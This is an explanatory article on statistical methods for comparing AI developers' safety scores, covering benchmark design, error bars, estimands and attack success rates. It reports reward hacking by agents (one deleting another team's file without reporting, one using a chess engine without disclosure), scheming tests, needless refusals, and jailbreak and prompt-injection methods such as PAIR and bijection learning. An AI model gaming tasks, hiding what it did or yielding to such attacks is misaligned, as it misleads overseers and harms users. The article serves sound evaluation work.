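# Statistical methods for comparing safety performance across frontier AI developers

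## How developers' safety is compared today

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, test them for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, as do government institutes, universities and specialist firms. A tester usually gives a model a series of questions or situations and analyses its responses. People then compare scores across developers and rank the developers by how often their models behave unsafely. Whether such a ranking is sound is mostly a statistical question that depends on what the test measured, how much chance affected the scores, and whether every model was tested under the same conditions.

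On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, published such a ranking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) uses a loophole to satisfy the scoring without doing the work. The term comes from training models by trial and reward, where, according to NIST, the US standards agency, a model can settle on unintended solutions that still earn a high reward. Some of the scores below come from the tracker's front page, and the rest come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

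| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

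The conclusion that OpenAI's agents cheat less than Anthropic's holds only if evaluators applied the same standard for cheating to both companies' models. The gap of 3.3 points must be larger than chance alone would produce if the same agents repeated the same tasks. Tools, settings and instructions must have matched, and neither company can have trained its models on the test material (Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason). The tasks must also resemble the work people give to agents, which is probably the hardest condition to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from such results beyond the settings of the test.

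The table also ranks models, and each developer has several. Google's entries range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a far wider spread than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. Gemini 4 Neon did better than Claude Opus 5 but worse than Claude Opus 5.5, so whether Anthropic's agents cheat less than Google's depends on which models are compared.

### Benchmarks, runs and rates

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test situations and a rule for scoring what a model does in them. Each situation, called a scenario or an item, is a prompt, a conversation, or a task with tools. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

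A run is one execution of one model on one scenario. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can cheat in one run of the cache scenario and behave well in the next. A judge, which can be a human expert, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each run was unsafe. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and model judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. The unsafe rate is the share of runs that the judge marks as unsafe. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests before the model sees them or dangerous answers before the user does.

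The measured rate of reward hacking depends on what the tester counts, and it can change with the wording of the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was taking a test of its ability at chess and gave it access to a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a short definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of 5 runs. Hoang suggests that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. This is plausible, but Astra did not disclose the program in its final output in any of the 20 runs, which fits that explanation less well. These results come from one scenario and only 25 runs.

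Press accounts of the tracker also confuse scenarios with runs. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios. That cannot be right, because the benchmark has 25 scenarios, so one scenario is 4%. Gray Swan defines the figure as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios", which is the share of runs containing a cheat in each scenario, averaged across scenarios.

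The front page of Gray Swan's tracker gives neither the number of runs per scenario nor a margin of error. Faisal reports 25 scenarios across 11 environments, five runs of each variant, and a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. These details still don't establish the number of runs behind each score. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% fits, as one cheat in 125 runs, but 4.1% does not, so either some scenarios have several variants or some runs were not counted.

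### What a margin of error means

A coin is enough to explain the range around that 4.1%. Toss it 100 times and suppose it lands heads 58 times. The estimate of its true chance of heads is 58%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and for a share p from n independent tosses it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side, here from 48% to 68%. The 95% describes the method: over many repeated studies, ranges computed this way contain the true value 95% of the time. An even 50% lies inside this one, so 58 heads are compatible with a fair coin.

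A significance test addresses the same question by assuming that the coin is fair and calculating how often 100 tosses would produce a number of heads that differs from 50 by 8 or more. This probability, called the p-value, is about 13%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so 58 heads do not count as evidence of a loaded coin.

Comparing two coins is harder, because chance affects both. If one coin gives 50 heads in 100 tosses and another gives 58, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, and two identical fair coins would show a gap that large more than one time in four. A ranking of models needs the same calculation for each pair of neighbours, with unsafe runs in place of heads. The simple formula is meant for independent results, such as coin tosses, but five runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other,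 so the formula gives too narrow a range.

### Independent trackers

Comparisons between developers currently come in four forms: trackers that outsiders run, tests that two rivals run on each other, expert grades for company conduct, and reports that developers publish about their own models.

Gray Swan's tracker is the broadest recent example of an outside comparison. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and it covers four catastrophic risk areas (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones, such as data protection and bias. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, tests new releases on them and publishes the results. It also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. These competitions have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024, and they supply many of the attacks Gray Swan uses in its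 tests.

Models rank differently on different benchmarks. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Google's models did best on the benchmark for this attack. According to iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, it was 94.3%. The tracker's scores for chemical and biological misuse are chances of a break within one attempt, so they can't be compared directly with these figures.

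The models were not all given the same tests either. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon's has eight. Reward hacking results are available for 20 models and chemical misuse results for 54. An overall average would therefore compare developers on different sets of tests.

Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and says that it controls its findings. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is developing 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier prompt-injection competition that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None of this is evidence of bias, but outside testers need access and income, and developers can provide both. NPR found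 that evaluators in general work under a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. Independence here means only that the developer did not run the test, not that the evaluator has no business with the developer.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ranks four models by the cost of finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its own rules. Its staff ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, and counted an attack as universal when it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,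 so FAR.AI could only set a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost for those two. The hundredfold gap is large enough that sampling error hardly affects the split between the two pairs, but the test can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, pairs every adversarial prompt in *Fortress* with a harmless one on a similar subject. It publishes one score for how far a model goes along with the harmful requests and another for how often it refuses the harmless ones. Many rankings lack the second score, which is needed because a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

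### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

That trade-off complicated the best-known comparison that developers have run themselves. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that each company gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters. The results therefore describe models with less protection than the versions customers used.

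Anthropic and OpenAI tested for different behaviors in their joint evaluation exercise. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user who is wrong), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude models follow the right instruction when instructions conflict, whether they resist jailbreaks, how often they make things up, and whether they scheme (pursue their own goals by deception).

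Anthropic's team rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks or design bioweapons. Techzine lists o4-mini among the models that more often cooperated with misuse, while Bowman and colleagues group it with o3 in their summary. On OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. Claude ranks higher if only false statements count as failures, but the order may well reverse if unanswered questions count too.

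To test for scheming, OpenAI used 13 agent scenarios from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports average scheming rates below 25%, with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at both the top and the bottom of the list. Each scenario makes up nearly 8% of the score.

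In each half of the exchange, one team applied the same tests to rival products, which is a better design than two separate self-assessments. But that team worked for one of the rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* also quotes Anthropic as writing that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", meaning choices that another team could reasonably have made differently. If those choices suit the models a team knows best, the comparison will be biased even if nobody cheated.

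### Grades for company conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of independent experts gives AI companies letter grades. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies and 33 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−.

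The index's grades mainly reflect conduct, such as whether a company has published a safety framework, lets outsiders test its models, or protects whistleblowers. Benchmark scores are one input, under the domain for current harms. A company can therefore have the best grade and a model that does worse than a rival's on a given test, without either result being wrong. The uncertainty in the grades comes from disagreement among experts and from how the index weighs its domains, so running a model more often would not reduce it.

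### Developers' own reports

Most public safety figures come from the developers, who publish them in model cards or system cards when they release a model. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Concordia AI, which tracks 15 developers' models for catastrophic risks, similarly criticises the self-assessments in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* for lacking standardisation and independent verification.

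Even honest and careful safety reports are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports "not_unsafe", the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's own content policy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports a "harmless response rate" on requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy. Each company wrote its own prompts and applied its own rules, so the two rates measure different things, although both look like one minus an unsafe rate. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company's approach "varies depending on the specific behavior under assessment", and describes safeguards that xAI added so that Grok 4 refuses requests for help with weapons. A refusal rate measured with such safeguards on is hardly comparable to Bowman and colleagues' results, which they obtained with some safeguards off.

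McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to improve reporting with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how developers should describe their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and they provide a three-page template. A developer who follows the standard reports what the test measures and why that matters for a real threat, how the items were scored, how the testers set up the model, how well the model did and with what uncertainty, and how the result affected decisions. This would let a reader see that two tests differ, but the standard doesn't make developers use the same test, and it covers only chemical and biological risks.

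Some arithmetic shows why better reporting is not enough. Suppose developer A reports an unsafe rate of 2% on its own test, and developer B reports 4% on its own. The gap between the two reports splits into two parts, chance aside:

When developers A and B are each scored on their own test, A's score minus B's score is the sum of two differences. The first is A's score minus B's score on A's test, which compares the developers. The second is B's score on A's test minus B's score on its own test, which compares the tests.

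The difference between A's reported rate of 2% and B's reported rate of 4% has two parts. The first is the difference between the models on A's test, which is what the reader wants to know. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two tests. If B's model would score 1% on A's test, the sum in percentage points is (2 − 1) + (1 − 4) = −2. A's model is then twice as unsafe as B's on A's test, although A reports half of B's rate. More runs would reduce the chance error in both reports but would not change the second part. Finding the 1% requires running B's model on A's test.

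## Which quantity a comparison estimates

Running both developers' models on the same test removes the difference between tests, but it doesn't determine which quantity the scores should estimate. A rate of 4% on 25 scenarios describes those runs. Someone who ranks developers usually wants to know something broader, such as how often a model would misbehave in the work that customers give it. The estimand is the precisely defined quantity that a score should estimate.

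Drug regulators have the most developed rules for defining what a comparison estimates. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline, distinguishes the estimand (the target) from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). Trial planners define an estimand by specifying the treatments, the patient population, the outcome recorded for each patient, and the summary across the population. In a safety comparison, these become the models and their settings, the population of scenarios, the verdict on each run, and the unsafe rate. The guideline also requires planners to choose the target before they choose the data. With AI leaderboards, the benchmark usually comes first, and readers decide afterwards what its score estimates.

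*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a 2026 audit of evidence on AI progress, treats a benchmark result as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, argues that a leaderboard row describes a whole configuration, including the harness, tools and stopping rule. A claim about the model alone would require testing several models in each harness and each model in several harnesses.

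A benchmark percentage can refer to two different quantities. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists several assumptions needed to generalize beyond the benchmark, including that the test data are independent of the model and come from the same distribution as the cases of interest. Safety benchmarks fit the second assumption poorly because their scenarios are not a random sample of all dangerous situations. Staff write them, so they tend to cover only the situations staff have thought of.

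### Coherence and validity

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates description, inference and evaluation in comparisons of attack success rates. It illustrates them with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that more patients survived on the new treatment describes the patients in the trial. Saying that it would also do better among other patients is an inference, which needs at least a significance test. Saying that the new treatment is superior is an evaluation, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure given side effects, cost and access. Someone who calls one model safer than another because attacks succeeded 40% of the time against it and 65% against the other makes all three claims.

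The next step is to state what an attack success rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion s, which states exactly which responses count as the forbidden behaviour;
- a distribution of goals D, meaning the harmful requests that matter and how often each occurs;
- a set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows and how many resources the attacker has.

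Together with a rule for combining several attempts, these fix a probability. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, it is

α = P(the response to a request drawn from D meets criterion s).

Testers do not observe α directly. They estimate it with the attack success rate, replacing D with a list of prompts and s with a judge.

Two rates are worth comparing only if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this condition conceptual coherence. If the researchers in the medical example had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, doctors would dismiss the result, even if the trial were larger. The other condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison,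 although chance can still make it imprecise.

Developers' own figures often don't measure the same quantity. VentureBeat compared OpenAI's prompt-injection score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, with Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5%. OpenAI's score measures robustness, so it corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7%. But OpenAI tested known attacks on one surface, the connectors that link the model to other services, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapts to what the model does. The two rates therefore don't show which developer's model is harder to hijack.

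A coherent comparison can still be invalid. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, or some of the prompts may not be harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 "harmful" prompts in 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that the adult-content category included a request for tips on using dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts on political activities, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. A model that gives useful answers to the harmless prompts gets a worse safety score.

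A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks on 53 models and finds that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

Using the same procedure for every model is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If one of two developers has trained its model on the test material, the same test measures different things in their models. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results are still comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

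### One attempt or many

Differences in the rule for combining attempts seriously distort comparisons in practice, because a success rate after one try and a success rate after hundreds are reported under the same name. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper on a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older method, GCG, which searches for a string of characters that jailbreaks the model when added to a prompt.

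For GCG, the testers generated one response per harmful prompt. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per prompt (eight under each of 49 settings). They then used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one and counted a success if the judge agreed it was harmful. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%, so almost any method would look strong on that measure.

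Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 100 harmful prompts and 49 responses per prompt under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% under nearly all settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steeply with temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

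They also tested simply repeating the same request. At least one of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at high temperature succeeded for 83% of the 160 prompts from the study of 17 jailbreaks. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% (±4 points) with about 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the more elaborate jailbreaks scored below 60%.

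The same effect can make two models look equally safe when they are not. Suppose that in model A, 10% of scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail, while in model B every scenario fails 5% of the time. On one attempt, A scores 0.10 × 0.5 = 5%, and so does B. After 15 attempts at each scenario, A has almost certainly failed on all its weak scenarios and on no others:

A: 0.10 × (1 − 0.5¹⁵) ≈ 10%

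B: 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

| What the score estimates | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure on one attempt, averaged over scenarios | 5% | 5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one failure in 15 attempts | 10% | 54% |
| Chance of failure on one attempt at the model's weakest scenario | 50% | 5% |

A is safer against attackers who bring their own goals and keep trying, while B is safer against attackers who know where each model is weak and need only that one scenario. More runs wouldn't determine which of the three rows matters, though A's 5% and B's 5% have different standard errors.

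If a model's average failure rate on one attempt is p, and attempts are independent with a fixed chance of failure for each scenario, then its rate of failing at least once in k attempts lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The rate is p when a share p of scenarios always fail and the others never do, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ when every scenario has the same chance of failure. A published one-attempt rate of 5% is therefore compatible with any rate from 5% to 54% over 15 attempts.

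Real models fall between the limits. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten, and 63% within 100. If all scenarios were equally weak, the last two rates would be at their upper limits of about 38% and 99%. The observed rate is close to the limit at ten attempts but far below it at 100, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than the average suggests.

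The ranking of models doesn't always depend on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two of its own models. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5's rate is lower by a factor of two to three on both measures. Readers can check this only if a comparison reports both rates.

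Which number to prefer depends on the harm. When criminals hide an instruction on a web page that thousands of agents will visit once each, the one-attempt rate is the better measure, because multiplying it by the number of visits gives the expected number of hijacked agents. When one success is enough, as with instructions for a weapon, the better measure is the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as an attacker can make before the developer blocks the account.

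### What "safer" leaves open

The estimand depends on several other choices, and the claim that developer X is safer than developer Y has no definite meaning until someone has made those choices.

One is whether to test the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Drug trials have a close parallel. Some patients take additional medicine during a trial, and ICH accepts two different questions about them: how patients fare with whatever else they take, and how they would have fared if no additional medicine had been available. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against a system with a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Customers of the protected product face the lower figure. The higher one matters for anyone who gets the model without the protection, such as the developer's own staff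 or a thief who steals it. Comparing X's protected model with Y's unprotected one answers neither question. (In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards, so where the attack takes place can matter more than the protection.)

Another question is whether a model counts as safe if it fails to do harm only because it is incompetent. The chance of harm is the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Suppose model C attempts 40% of harmful tasks and completes 10% of those, while model D attempts 5% and completes 90%. C causes harm in 4.0% of tasks and D in 4.5%. C causes slightly less harm today, but D refuses much more often, and C's advantage will disappear if its developer makes the next version more capable without making it more cautious. The rate of completed harm is probably the better estimand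 for deciding whether to release the current model, but the rate of attempts is better for judging the developer's safety training.

Borderline answers raise the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 answered several of the political prompts with advice too thin for a person without technical skills to use. These answers are failures under a criterion that counts any compliance as unsafe, but not under one that counts only useful help.

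Needless refusals also count against a model. In cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unsafe answer is relative to a needless refusal, and on how common harmful requests are. Suppose model X answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 12% of harmless ones, while model Y answers 4% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, X is better if one unsafe answer is worse than four needless refusals. But among 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are harmful, X gives 2 unsafe answers and Y gives 4, while X refuses 7,992 more harmless requests. X is then better only if one unsafe answer is worse than 3,996 needless refusals, which may well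 be true for help with biological weapons but is hardly true for rude jokes.

What a comparison estimates also depends on whose rules testers apply. If testers judge each model by its own developer's policy, they measure how well developers keep their promises, and a developer with lax rules can score well more easily. If they judge all models by one common policy, they measure harm by a single standard, but some models will lose points for answers that their developers deliberately allow. Both measures are useful, but the common policy is better for ranking safety, because otherwise a developer could improve its rank by deleting a rule.

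A ranking of developers needs one number per developer, but a developer has many models. A common solution is to use the flagship model to represent the company. For example, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) used o3 for OpenAI and Llama 4 for Meta. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the section on risk assessment covers "current flagship models". Seven reviewers weigh the evidence at their own discretion, and the institute averages their grades.

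Other weights can change a developer's average greatly, because its models can differ so much. Google's three models in Gray Swan's reward-hacking table scored 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%. If 80% of Google's agent work ran on the best model and 10% on each of the others, the average would be 14.5%. With 80% on the worst and 10% on each of the others, it would be 52.9%. Usage shares are the natural weights for estimating the harm customers encounter, but developers rarely publish them. For deliberate misuse, it makes more sense to use the worst-scoring available model, since an attacker can pick it.

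### The objection that every definition is arbitrary

A sceptic would be partly right to say that any fixed definition of safety is arbitrary and that a ranking merely reflects the taste of whoever chose the definition. No fact about the world makes 15 attempts the correct number, or gives biological weapons exactly three times the weight of privacy violations.

Many useful measures are conventions. Chouldechova and colleagues mention gross domestic product (GDP) and the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. Economists could have defined GDP differently, but a country's figure is still informative because everyone uses the same definition and knows roughly what it leaves out. A safety score can work in the same way if its definition is public and the evaluator fixed it before seeing which developer it favours.

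Huang measures how much the arbitrary part matters by calculating how far the weights of the scenario types would have to move before the leader loses its lead. Suppose a benchmark has two scenario types with equal weight. X's unsafe rate is 4 points lower than Y's on one type and 2 points higher on the other, so X leads by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. With weight w on the type where X is better, the lead is 4w − 2(1 − w), which reaches zero at w = 1/3. A tie therefore requires moving about 17 percentage points of weight from that type to the other. Huang adds the weight removed from one type to the weight added to the other and calls the total, here 0.33, the sign-flip radius. If X is better on every type, no choice of weights can reverse the order, so the sceptic's objection to the weights fails. The calculation covers only the scenario types in the benchmark, and it doesn't help with disputes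 over the success criterion or the safeguards.

Most jailbreak methods have adjustable parts, and papers tend to report the setting that worked best. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose that testers report the success rate for every setting they tried, along with the best rate, the mean and two other measures. Variant sensitivity, (best − mean) / best, is zero when all settings work equally well and close to one when the best rate is far above the mean. Union coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeded.

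One experiment tested two attacks on small open models with 100 harmful prompts. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites its prompt in response to the target's answers. The PAIR runs used three styles of persuasion and one to three rounds of rewriting. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a secret code and sends the request in that code. Those runs varied how much of the alphabet the code changes and how many examples the target sees.

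| Attack | Target model | Settings | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

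Under bijection learning, Llama looks almost five times as safe as Mistral by the best setting, but only about twice as safe by union coverage. Mistral is safer than Qwen against PAIR but less safe against bijection learning, whichever column you use.

Maple and colleagues discuss the objection that the best setting is the right one to report because a competent attacker would use it. They agree that this result is meaningful and want to keep it, but they argue that it understates what a persistent attacker can reach, because an attacker can switch between settings and different settings break different prompts. They expect that accounting for this would take little extra work, because anyone who has found the best setting has already run the others.

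The proposal is still partly arbitrary, because the mean depends on which settings the testers include. In the bijection test on Mistral, 30 of the 36 settings changed all or part of the alphabet, and most of these barely worked. The other six left the alphabet unchanged, and so sent the request without any code. They averaged 66%. If the testers had included only those six, variant sensitivity would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80.

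Union coverage has a different weakness, which follows from the experiments on repeated attempts. Maple and colleagues ran each prompt once under each of the 36 bijection settings. If the models' answers varied at random, some prompts that failed under the best setting would have succeeded when it was repeated. Part of the gap between 81% and 100% may therefore come from trying 36 times rather than from varying the settings. A fair test would also run the best setting 36 times on each prompt.

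The evidence also comes from two attacks on small models, because testing closed flagship models under dozens of settings would have been too expensive. Anthropic already publishes results for a smaller range of settings. According to VentureBeat, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by surface, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on. If rival developers published the same breakdown for the same attacks, readers could compare developers in the setting that matches their own.

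## Repeated sampling and error bars

Even when two developers' models face the same attacks, with the same judge, number of attempts and safeguards, their scores contain chance error from two sources. The first is scenario noise, which comes from the choice of scenarios. Another team testing the same behaviour would have written different scenarios, and the models would have done somewhat better or worse on them. The second is run noise, which arises because the models' answers vary from run to run, so repeating the test on the same scenarios would give slightly different scores. Running every scenario more often reduces run noise but not scenario noise.

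Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic that much of the later work cites, derives a formula that covers both. Let x be a scenario's own probability of an unsafe run, and suppose a tester runs each of n scenarios K times. The scenario's score s is the share of its K runs that were unsafe, which equals x plus a random error that averages zero. Variance is the usual measure of spread, and the standard error is its square root. A single run varies around x with variance σ² = x(1 − x), so the mean of K independent runs has variance σ²/K. The probability x also differs between scenarios, with variance Var(x). Because the run errors average zero whatever x is, the two variances add up:

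Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]/K,

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² across scenarios. The benchmark score is the mean of n such values. If the scenarios are independent of each other, its variance is n times smaller:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Increasing n shrinks both terms, while increasing K shrinks only the run noise.

Model A from the earlier example fails half the time on 10% of scenarios and never on the rest, so its average unsafe rate is 5%. Its variance between scenarios is Var(x) = 0.10 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and its run noise is E[σ²] = 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. Model B fails 5% of the time on every scenario, so Var(x) is zero and E[σ²] = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With 100 scenarios, the standard errors in percentage points are:

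| Runs per scenario | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 0 |

A tester who treats the 1,000 runs in the second row as independent gets a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points, for both models. That is right for B but less than half the correct figure for A. This formula is always right when each scenario is run only once (K = 1), because the two terms then add up to p(1 − p) for any model.

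More runs can't remove this limit for a small benchmark. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, and at that size model A's standard error never falls below 3 points. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on that benchmark was 3.3 points. If Claude's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, as A's are, 500 runs would leave almost as much doubt as five about whether the gap would hold on a new set of scenarios. If they are spread evenly, more runs would help a lot. Scenario-level results would show which is the case.

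### More runs or more scenarios

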